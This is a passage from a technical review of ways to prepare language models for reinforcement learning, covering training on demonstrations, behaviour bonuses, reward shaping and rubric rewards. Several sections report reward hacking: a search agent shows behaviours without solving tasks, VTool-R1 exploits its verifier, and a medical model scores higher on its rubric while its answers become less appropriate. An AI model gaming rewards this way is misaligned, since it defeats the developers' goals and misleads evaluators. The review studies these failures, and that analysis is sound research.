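All these demonstrations came from the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with more general text. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the behaviours and others that showed almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens. Llama trained on the first set then learned Countdown about as well as Qwen, while Llama trained on the second improved little. However, the researchers had told the larger model to include the behaviours in the first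 set but not in the second, so that model may have added some that the original pages lacked. The result supports training on text rich in these behaviours, but doesn't establish that selecting existing pages is enough to obtain it.

Countdown is also an unusually favourable case. Checking a result means comparing two numbers, and most of the task is trying and rejecting combinations. A wrong solution can reject combinations correctly almost throughout and go wrong only at the end, which may be why the student learned so well from wrong solutions.

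### How much of a behaviour to demonstrate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to eight kinds of puzzle in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each kind with reinforcement learning alone and collected the solutions it wrote. They then fine-tuned the original model on either the right or the wrong solutions and ran reinforcement learning again. Wrong solutions produced the same pattern of gains and losses as right ones in every kind of puzzle except one, which involved statements about whether other statements were true.

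They also shuffled a set of demonstrations so that each puzzle came with the reasoning for a different one. This kept the format and the wording of the backtracks, but training on the shuffled set worked very poorly, and on Countdown the reward stalled after a small initial rise. Evidently the form of backtracking is not enough, and a demonstration can be useful even if it ends in a wrong answer, as long as its reasoning is about the puzzle it is paired with.

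In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues varied the amount of backtracking by using puzzle-solving programs, instead of a teacher model, to write demonstrations with an exact number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the reasoning entered a wrong branch, returned to the last valid point and continued correctly. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Arc-1D, the task is to find the rule that turns one row of cells into another.

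| Backtracks per demonstration | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The best number of demonstrations was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and five for Sudoku. Llama-3.2-3B followed the same pattern, except that it did slightly better on Sudoku with ten. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen also did best on Sudoku with five but scored zero with one or ten, so training on this puzzle, the hardest, was sensitive to the number used. Without demonstrations, that Qwen model earned only the small reward for using the right format on Sudoku and never learned to solve the puzzle.

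In Countdown, training on demonstrations with three backtracks gave a worse result than training on demonstrations with none, even though the former were longer. A developer who selects demonstrations with as much checking and backtracking as possible could therefore make a model worse at tasks that need little of either. Finding the right amount takes experiments on the task itself.

### Priming a search agent

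Web search is a harder test, because an agent can't confirm an answer by comparing two numbers. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned students on the three equal-sized sets of Gemini trajectories described earlier, then gave every student the same 300 steps of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The scores below are Qwen3-1.7B's averages over three web benchmarks.

| Demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
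| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Random sample | 12.5 | 18.4 | 5.9 |
| Correct answers only | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| All four behaviours | 11.8 | 22.3 | 10.5 |

The student trained on behaviours scored lowest of the three fine-tuned students before reinforcement learning and highest after it. A developer who compared the training sets right after fine-tuning would have chosen one that led to a lower final score.

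The paper's headline result, a 37.2% improvement over reinforcement learning alone, is for the other student, Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 14.5 to 19.9. Qwen's relative gain was larger, at about 60%. Both figures compare a primed model with one that saw no demonstrations. For Qwen, a random sample of Gemini's attempts provided 4.5 of the 8.4 points, so more than half of the benefit came from imitating Gemini without selecting among its attempts.

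Comparing the selected demonstrations with the set containing only correct answers better measures the effect of selection. Qwen scored 2.3 points higher with the selected demonstrations. For Llama, the paper reports an overall score of 13.3 with the correct-answer set, but the three benchmark scores in the same row average 17.4. Using that average reduces Llama's gain from 6.6 points to 2.5. On seven multi-hop benchmarks, the gains were 1.6 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama.

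Some of these margins are small. Qwen's lead on the GAIA benchmark is four questions out of 103, and on WebWalkerQA the two students were almost level (37.2 and 36.8). Jin and colleagues report one score per condition and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Still, the set selected for behaviour came first for both students on both kinds of task, which would be unlikely if the selection made no difference.

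### Behaviour, correctness or length

Jin and colleagues conclude that behaviour matters more than correctness when preparing a student for reinforcement learning. Their main evidence comes from two training sets in which every trajectory showed all four behaviours, one with only right answers and the other with only wrong ones. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored 11.3 with the right answers and 9.3 with the wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 23.6 and 23.5.

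The calculation above suggests why this can happen. Demonstrations make the behaviour more frequent whether or not they reach the right answer, and the outcome reward then reinforces the attempts in which the behaviour helps. Together with the results on Countdown and on the eight puzzles, this is good evidence that a student can learn from failed attempts, though it doesn't rule out a small benefit from right answers. The mixed set, with about half its answers right, scored 22.3, below both the all-right and the all-wrong sets. There is no obvious reason for a mixture to score below both, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

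It is less certain that the behaviours caused the lead, because the demonstrations selected for them were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps against 3.9 for those selected only for correct answers. Even demonstrations with both correct answers and the behaviours averaged 5.9 steps. A student that imitates long demonstrations learns to keep searching, and each further search can bring in new information. Jin and colleagues count the increase in steps as one of the benefits of priming, but a student might also learn to keep searching from long demonstrations that lack some of the behaviours.

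The placeholder control in the Countdown study doesn't settle this, because placeholder tokens add length without information, whereas extra searches add both. A better control would match trajectories for length and vary only the behaviours, or limit every trained student to the same number of searches.

The comparison of one behaviour with four has a similar weakness. With 10,000 steps of demonstrations each, Qwen scored 17.4 when every trajectory had to show verification and 19.7 when every trajectory had to show all four behaviours. But Gemini verified in 72% of its randomly sampled attempts, so selecting for verification alone barely changes which trajectories are included. The experiment therefore nearly repeats the comparison of random selection with selection for all four behaviours, and it doesn't show which of the other three helped. Nearly all the difference came from one benchmark,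 WebWalkerQA.

Jin and colleagues attribute the primed student's gains to exploration. They tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token gets nearly all of it. The unprimed student's entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning and its accuracy soon levelled off, while the primed student kept trying varied approaches and improved for longer. They also ruled out the possibility that priming merely taught the format for search commands, because the unprimed student mastered the format within 20 steps and still finished far behind.

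One trajectory in the paper complicates the claim that the student learned to reason this way. The primed Qwen correctly answers a question about enrolment in a clinical trial of acne patients, but partway through, its reasoning switches to checking a quotation against an article by Greetham, and then to a US Geological Survey page on aquatic species. These passages match, word for word, the paper's own examples of verification and authority evaluation. Either the student recited demonstrations that had nothing to do with the question, or someone pasted the examples in to illustrate the behaviours. The searches themselves were sensible and narrowed in on the trial's registration number. If the output is genuine, the recited passages were unrelated to the useful searches, but a judge model counting behaviours would still have credited them.

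The paper reports how often the primed student showed each behaviour during fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the behaviours persisted through the stage in which the score improved most.

Developers continue to filter for right answers. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses the causes of changes in data. Claude Opus 4.8 generated candidate trajectories, and the developers fine-tuned the agent on 1,200 that reached the correct diagnosis. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on writing database queries, covers problems the student can't yet solve. The researchers show the model the reference answer, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and keep the reasoning if the resulting query returns the right data. They also remove reasoning that reveals the model had seen the answer. This produces correct demonstrations of hard problems, but reasoning written towards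 a known answer contains less real searching than an attempt that could have failed.

If the developer will stop after fine-tuning, it makes sense to keep only trajectories with right answers, since training on those gave Qwen the higher score at that point. If reinforcement learning will follow and trajectories are plentiful, the developer can require both the behaviours and a right answer. If trajectories are scarce, these experiments suggest also keeping the failed ones that show the behaviours.

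### When the student needs demonstrations at all

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning takes time and requires teacher output, and several studies from 2026 measured what happens without it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the reward provides little reliable information. They trained models on only eight problems, or with 70% of the answer labels wrong, or with a reward for agreeing with the model's own most common answer.

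Models differed in how they learned from a weak reward. Trained on eight maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct neared its maximum training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on a separate maths test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach that stage and gained 29.7 points. A judge model often rated Llama's reasoning as not supporting its correct answers, which suggests that Llama had memorised them. Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithful when the written steps are enough to justify the answer and are consistent with it.

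Llama's answers were also more varied than Qwen's, but this variety didn't help Llama, whose reasoning was disconnected from its answers. Variety was associated with better learning only among faithful answers, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining priming by exploration.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve Llama before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems, once with full reasoning traces and once with final solutions only. Fine-tuning on traces modestly improved results when reinforcement learning used eight problems or the majority-answer reward, but not when it used wrong labels. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone didn't improve results in any of the three conditions. The best results in all three came from training the model first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on the traces.

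The study describes the traces as necessary, which is slightly too strong, because the model with extra mathematical training also made modest progress on final solutions when the labels were noisy. All the traces ended in correct answers, and nobody selected them for particular behaviours. The study therefore supports showing the student how to reason, but does not identify which parts of the reasoning the student needs.

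Results from other studies differ on whether fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is worthwhile, and much of the difference seems to depend on how far the task is from what the student already does. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model has to build a small database and look facts up in it. With reinforcement learning alone, the model did not use the database and answered from memory, even when it earned a reward for the right format. *InftyThink+* (2026) reports that training collapsed without initial fine-tuning when the reasoning had to follow an unfamiliar structure. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), on visual puzzles that require tools, fine-tuning first added about 25 points on one task and 20 on another. Both tasks have well-defined solutions, and the paper suggests that reinforcement learning alone may be better for more open-ended tasks.

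Fine-tuning can also be useless or harmful. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), fine-tuning on reasoning traces lowered a video question-answering model's score on one benchmark from 66.0 to 60.1. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 61.7, whereas reinforcement learning without the traces reached 66.1. The paper describes such traces as expensive and often noisy. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which models that handle images and text imitated uninformative or incorrect reasoning steps, which hurt later reinforcement learning.

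*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), which also trained a search agent, is the closest counterexample to Jin and colleagues' finding. Its students reached comparable final scores whether or not they were fine-tuned on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, training occasionally collapsed into garbled commands. This never happened after fine-tuning, so the demonstrations improved stability but not the final result. The agent was also rewarded for individual steps that uncovered useful facts, which may provide some of the benefit that demonstrations provide when only the final answer is rewarded. The study also didn't select its demonstrations for behaviour.

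These results suggest a test that takes little compute. Before collecting demonstrations, a developer can sample the untrained student several hundred times and count how often the behaviour appears. If it appears regularly, and attempts with the behaviour succeed more often than attempts without it, reinforcement learning may be enough. If it almost never appears, the student probably needs demonstrations.

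The length of fine-tuning also matters. Jin and colleagues found no further gain on WebWalkerQA from priming with more than 5,000 steps of demonstrations, and in the database study even early versions of the fine-tuned model performed about as well as later ones after reinforcement learning. But stopping too early can be risky. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracked a model's performance on programming problems while it learned from reasoning traces. Between training steps 10 and 20, its average output grew from about 1,000 tokens to 14,600 and its accuracy fell from 38.4% to 14.8%, as the model picked up the length of the demonstrations before it could make use of it. Accuracy recovered later as the outputs became shorter and more controlled.

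Some student models barely learn the behaviour. *Project Aletheia* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on logic problems whose solutions showed explicit backtracking. The model backtracked on 2 of 40 test problems. A control model trained on the same kind of solutions with the backtracking removed never did.

### Whether distillation adds abilities

A broader dispute about what each kind of training can do underlies the case for priming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The paper uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high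 pass@k can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt rarely shows.

Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In Yue and colleagues' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that, for most of those problems, at least one answer was reached by valid reasoning.

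By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored above its base model at every $k$, and Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the student lacked. Their conclusion rests on that one model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples. Priming on a thousand puzzles or 20,000 search steps is a much smaller intervention and may only make existing patterns more common. Jin and colleagues found that selected demonstrations raised pass@8 more than random ones did, but eight attempts are too few to distinguish a new ability from one that was already present but rare.

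The limit on reinforcement learning also depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing and ordering problems by what the model can nearly solve extends its range beyond that of the base model. It also cites studies in which longer, carefully controlled training had the same effect. The claim that reinforcement learning can only amplify existing behaviours is therefore best read as describing ordinary training runs, in which the student has a limited number of attempts to discover a new one.

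Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found that distillation produced much higher scores than reinforcement learning alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on one DeepSeek-R1 solution to each of 920 past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, including the roughly 15% of solutions with wrong answers. The student averaged 61.2% on the 2024 competition. Three models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using different distilled models, so neither method scores higher in general.

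Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage to trying several approaches and monitoring one's own reasoning for mistakes. By GPT-4o's count, both behaviours appeared much more often in the distilled student's answers than in those of the models trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the difference is due to length, because the counts were per answer and the distilled student's answers were longer (about 14,000 tokens on the 2024 problems, compared with 7,900 for the best of the other models).

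They also tested whether the student had learned more than R1's vocabulary by preventing it from writing words such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". Its score on the 2024 problems fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still about equal to the best model trained with reinforcement learning alone. It tried another approach 4.4 times per answer, down from 7.9. In some answers it switched to Chinese to express the same doubts and changes of direction, which suggests that it had learned something about when to reconsider as well as the banned words. It is harder to tell how much of the lost accuracy came from suppressing this behaviour, because banning words as common as "but" and "me" also disrupts ordinary reasoning.

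## Rewarding the behaviour directly

A developer can add a behaviour reward instead of demonstrating the behaviour. This is an extra reward that the model receives for showing a specific behaviour, whatever the outcome. A judge model that can detect verification in a trajectory can also award points for it during training.

### A bonus for each behaviour

Jin and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B. They counted how many of their four behaviours appeared in each attempt and used the reward

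$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1 \times N$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $N$ is the number of different behaviours, from 0 to 4. Repeating a behaviour earned nothing extra. The table compares the result with the untrained model and with training on the outcome reward alone. The behaviour frequencies are averages over the three benchmarks.

| | Untrained | Outcome reward | Outcome and behaviour reward |
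| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information verification | 28.3% | 25.2% | 67.3% |
| Authority evaluation | 18.1% | 9.8% | 50.8% |
| Error recovery | 39.7% | 11.2% | 86.5% |
| WebWalkerQA score | 15.3 | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| GAIA score | 3.9 | 16.3 | 7.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam score | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The behaviours became much more common, but the student's score on WebWalkerQA was the same after training as before, while training on the outcome reward alone raised it by almost 11 points. The size of the GAIA gap is less certain. In the paper's main results, the student trained on the outcome reward alone scores 11.7 on GAIA, not 16.3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 11.7 is used, the gap shrinks to about four questions out of 103. The half-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam is too small to mean much.

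Jin and colleagues call this reward hacking, earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They think the student copied how the behaviours look without learning how they help solve a problem. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the student's checks ever changed its answers, and they tried only one student and one size of bonus.

The error-recovery rate of 86.5% supports this reading, as it is more than twice the rate in the random sample of Gemini's web-search attempts (36.2%), although the questions were different. A model can recover only from an error that it has made or claims to have made, so a bonus for recovery also rewards making errors or claiming to have made them. Some of the increase may also be a measurement artefact. If the same judge prompt was used to set the bonus and measure the frequencies, the student may have learned what that judge accepts.

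The student scored higher on the reward it was trained on than the student trained on the outcome reward alone. It showed about 1.6 more behaviours per attempt, counting only the three in the table, which added 0.16 to its reward. Its accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks was about 6 points lower, which lowered its reward by 0.06.

### When display pays better than success

An example with invented numbers shows how this trade-off arises. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model's way of choosing what to write next. Policy A answers correctly 30% of the time and shows one behaviour per attempt. Policy B produces all four behaviours, but only superficially, which interferes with the task, and it answers correctly 15% of the time. The bonus can be added for every attempt, as in the experiment, or only for correct answers, in which case $R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times (1 + 0.1N)$.

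| Policy | Success rate | Behaviours | Average reward, bonus always paid | Average reward, bonus only on success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| B | 15% | 4 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The first rule favours B and the second favours A. To see when this happens in general, let $b$ be the bonus per behaviour, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the success rates, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ the numbers of behaviours. If the bonus is always paid, B earns more when

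$$p_A - p_B < b\,(N_B - N_A)$$

If the bonus depends on success, and right attempts show as many behaviours as wrong ones, B earns more when

$$p_A - p_B < p_A \cdot \frac{b\,(N_B - N_A)}{1 + b N_B}$$

With the numbers above, A succeeds 30% of the time. Under the first rule, B earns more reward than A at any success rate above zero. Under the second, B needs a success rate of at least 23.6%, which is 6.4 percentage points below A's. The second rule always allows a smaller drop in success, and the allowed drop shrinks as the task gets harder. This matters for small models, which fail most of the time. A 26% success rate on WebWalkerQA contributes 0.26 to the reward, while going from no behaviours to four adds 0.40.

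Under either rule, a policy that answers as well as A and shows as many behaviours as B would earn more than both. How GRPO calculates its weights may explain why training didn't find such a policy. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, and half of them show one behaviour while the other half show two. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the weights are −1 and +1. These are as large as the weights for wrong and right answers in a group where half the attempts succeed. With the outcome reward alone, the all-wrong group would have no effect. On questions the student can't yet answer, the behaviour reward therefore trains it at full strength to show more behaviours, but provides no information about how to find the answer.

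Rewarding the behaviours only in attempts that reach the right answer removes this effect from hard questions but moves it to easy ones. If all 16 attempts are right, those that show more of the behaviours get the positive weights, whether or not the behaviours helped.

### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Adding rewards to guide a learner, known as reward shaping, is much older than language models. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states it, the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must be

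$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Developers nearly always set $\gamma$ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

With $\gamma = 1$, adding up the extra rewards over an attempt with $T$ steps makes all the intermediate potentials cancel:

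$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every attempt at a question starts from the same state $s_0$. If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for all of them, so it can't change which attempt is best.

Suppose the potential is the estimated chance that the student will reach the right answer. A check that exposes a mistake and raises this chance from 0.4 to 0.7 immediately receives a reward of 0.3. A sentence that announces a check but doesn't change the estimate receives no reward. When the attempt ends, the potential is set to zero, which cancels the rewards from the earlier steps and leaves only the outcome reward and the constant.

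A bonus for phrases doesn't have this form, because it adds 0.1 to the reward when the phrase appears and never subtracts it. To fit the formula, the potential would have to rise by 0.1 at the phrase and fall again by the end, which would cancel the bonus. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related protection for agents that can return to an earlier state, in which a loop adds exactly zero reward. A language model's text only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state, and its only protection is the cancellation over the whole attempt.

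*When LLM Reward Design Fails* also compares one-time and repeated bonuses. A bonus at every step can favour longer trajectories. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory gets the most reward. The reward that Jin and colleagues used gives a bonus at most once for each behaviour, so it avoids favouring longer trajectories but can still change which one gets the most reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that developers who shape rewards with a language model keep to the potential form or justify departing from it, because outside that form the model's bad outputs can change which policy is best.

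Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't make a student verify more than it needs to for right answers. It can only help the student find that policy sooner. It has no effect under GRPO with one reward per attempt, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant that shaping adds to every reward, so it is useful only with algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. Estimating the potential is also difficult. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) cites work in which shaping with success estimates from a different policy was harmful, so a teacher's chance of success from a given point may be a poor guide for a weaker student.

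The condition on the final state matters when the potential is a quality score for the reasoning. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses such a score, and the extra rewards then add up to the score of the finished response. That total differs between responses, so it can change which response is best unless another rule prevents it, such as one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

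### Paying only for behaviour that helps

Developers of models that answer questions about images have the most experience with bonuses that depend on success. These models can call tools, for example to crop an image and enlarge a detail, and developers want them to do so. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for one such model, DeepEyes, as the sum of an answer reward, a format reward and a bonus of 1 if the answer is right and the model called at least one tool. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) uses a similar rule for medical images.

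A bonus of 1 is large. If a right answer is also worth 1, the bonus doubles that value. Under the second condition above, a model that always calls a tool can then lose up to half its accuracy before its reward falls below that of a model that never calls one. The rule also doesn't depend on which tool the model called or whether the call contributed to the answer.

*VTool-R1* (2025) reports two failed attempts to reward tool use. When the developers penalised failed tool calls, the model soon stopped calling tools. When they added a bonus for successful tool use that led to a right answer, the model began exploiting the verifier to trigger the success signal. Making the bonus depend on a right answer therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

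*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) bases part of the bonus on whether a tool helps with the particular problem. The developers collect eight attempts at each problem and separate those that use an optional tool from those that don't. If the tool helped, the successful attempts that used it receive a bonus. This resembles the within-question comparison that would have strengthened the case for Gemini's behaviours. However, the paper also gives a smaller reward for any right answer reached with an optional tool, and warns that a model might collect rewards by continuing to crop after it has found the answer or by rotating an image that is already upright.

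An outcome reward alone doesn't separate useful tool calls from useless ones either. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audits models that had improved overall with tools and finds that many individual calls were redundant or misleading. The paper suggests that training on outcomes alone is a plausible common cause, but leaves testing this to future work. The test would compare matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

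*TACO* (2026) scores each tool call by its effect on whether the final answer is right, without using a judge model. A crop is rewarded if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and penalised if it does the reverse. The algorithm also assigns credit for the final answer to the parts of the text responsible for it, so correct reasoning before a harmful crop isn't penalised.

The same idea works for reasoning in text. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, split the task between a planner, which writes the reasoning, and an executor, a second model that reads the reasoning and produces the answer. They train only the planner. Its reward for reasoning $r$ on problem $x$ is

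$$R(x, r) = 0.5\,C + 0.5\,Q(x, r)\,\big(\hat{p}(x, r) - \hat{p}_0(x)\big)$$

where $C$ is 1 if the executor's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a separate model. The term in brackets, the uplift, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, estimated over repeated samples.

Reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 earns no extra reward if the executor succeeds equally often without it, so polished but useless text gains nothing. If the reasoning raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, the reward rises by 0.225, and if it lowers the rate by as much, the reward falls by 0.225. To train the scoring model, Han and colleagues took good reasoning for 6,000 problems and planted errors in it, such as a missing case or an unsupported jump, so that the model had to tell sound reasoning from plausible but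 flawed versions.

They compared this reward with one for correctness alone, in three model families with three runs each. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9% on programming and from 64.7% to 69.2% on maths. Llama-3.1-8B gained just under 2 points on both, and Qwen3-4B gained 2.4 on programming and 0.8 on maths. The gains are modest, but every model improved on both subjects. The method needs extra computation, because estimating the uplift requires running the executor several times on each piece of reasoning.

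Sometimes a program can measure quality, which makes a bonus for right answers much safer. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to write specifications, formal statements of what a program does. A verifier can prove that a specification is true of the program, but not that it is informative. For example, if a program finds the largest number in a list, one true specification is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list, but this would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

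Huang and colleagues therefore run the program, change its outputs to wrong ones, and count how many of these the specification rules out. In their example, a weak specification rejects one of four wrong outputs and scores 0.25, while a stronger one rejects three and scores 0.75. The score counts as a bonus only if the specification has passed the verifier. In relative terms, a 7-billion-parameter student trained this way passed verification about 50% more often than one that was only fine-tuned, and its specifications scored 26% higher on completeness. A phrase alone can't raise the score, which increases only when the specification excludes more wrong outputs. Few of the behaviours in a search agent's trajectory allow such a test.

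### Matching the teacher's steps

A developer can also reward the student for doing what the teacher did at the same point. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward of this kind for problems that a small model almost never solves, where an outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from.

1. Split a teacher's correct solution into steps. In maths a step might be an algebraic manipulation, and for a programming agent it is a command.
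2. Give the student the problem and the teacher's steps up to some point.
3. Let the student reason in its own words and then write the next step.
4. Compare that step with the teacher's and use the similarity as the reward. Output in the wrong format earns −1.
5. Update the student with GRPO, leaving out cases where all its attempts earned nearly the same reward.

The similarity is $2M/T$, where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the length of the passages they share. It is 1 for identical steps and 0 for steps with nothing in common. Attempts therefore earn different rewards even if none of them would have solved the problem. The comparison leaves out the student's reasoning before the step, so the student earns nothing for writing there that it will verify something.

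The reward still depends on wording. Suppose the teacher's step is "3x = 12". If the reward compares the steps character by character, a student that writes "3x = 15" scores 0.86, because six of the seven characters match. A student that skips to "x = 4" is right but scores only 0.67. Real steps are much longer, so a single wrong digit has even less effect on the score.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows its average score on four maths benchmarks.

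| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity step by step | 27.6 |
| Similarity step by step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations made the student considerably worse, and the outcome reward made no difference. The step-by-step reward used the same demonstrations and did better than either. Its lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because the individual scores reported for it average 26.9, not 27.6. A rival method, which starts the student near the end of the teacher's solution and works backwards with an outcome reward, averaged 26.6. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer can raise a score on either by 3.3 points. Using the step-by-step reward and then the outcome reward also helped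 a 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 19.5, compared with 17.7 with the outcome reward alone and 16.4 without training.

The results for programming agents are stronger. Deng and colleagues split 5,000 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single steps and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for matching Claude's commands. Given the files that needed changing, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 5.8% before training. A model fine-tuned from the same base fixed 8.4%, but it was trained on different trajectories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

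This method suits behaviours that take the form of actions. If the teacher runs the tests after an edit, the student earns reward for running them at that point. Nobody has to name the behaviour, and the teacher's trajectory determines when it is appropriate. However, the student earns the reward before the test results come back, so the method rewards it for running the tests but not for acting on the results. Deng and colleagues report that their student models learned to plan, adjust and verify between steps when solving maths problems. In one example, the student writes that it will substitute its answer into the original inequality and then does so.

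The approach requires teacher solutions that divide cleanly into steps and a student that can already produce sensible steps. As in ordinary imitation, the student practises only from positions the teacher reached.

### Rubrics as rewards

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check and no single correct sequence of steps. For these, developers often use a rubric. Jin and colleagues' reward was in effect a small rubric, with a weight of 1 for the right answer and 0.1 for each behaviour. In the usual form, a judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

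$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

The criteria can come from a stronger model's answers. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, includes a class of rubrics whose criteria distinguish between candidate responses. A developer can compare a teacher's responses with weaker ones, have a language model describe the differences, and turn those differences into criteria. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Tevin Wang and Chenyan Xiong that extracts rules from one language model and uses another to check whether responses satisfy them. That method inspired the pipeline Jin and colleagues used to find their four behaviours. A simpler option is to have the judge mark each response from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer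 by an expert or a stronger model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes this method as a baseline.

Rubric rewards improve small models' scores on the usual tests. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three models on 2,000 user queries to compare several ways of generating rubrics. Every method raised scores on two general benchmarks. With the best method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on one of them rose by 56% relative to the original model. The training can also be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average response also became a third shorter, so training on rubrics doesn't always produce padding. A check with a different judge was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was specific to the judge used in training.

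### How students exploit rubrics

Serious problems appear when researchers score the student on criteria it wasn't trained on. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a summed rubric. It reports two scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

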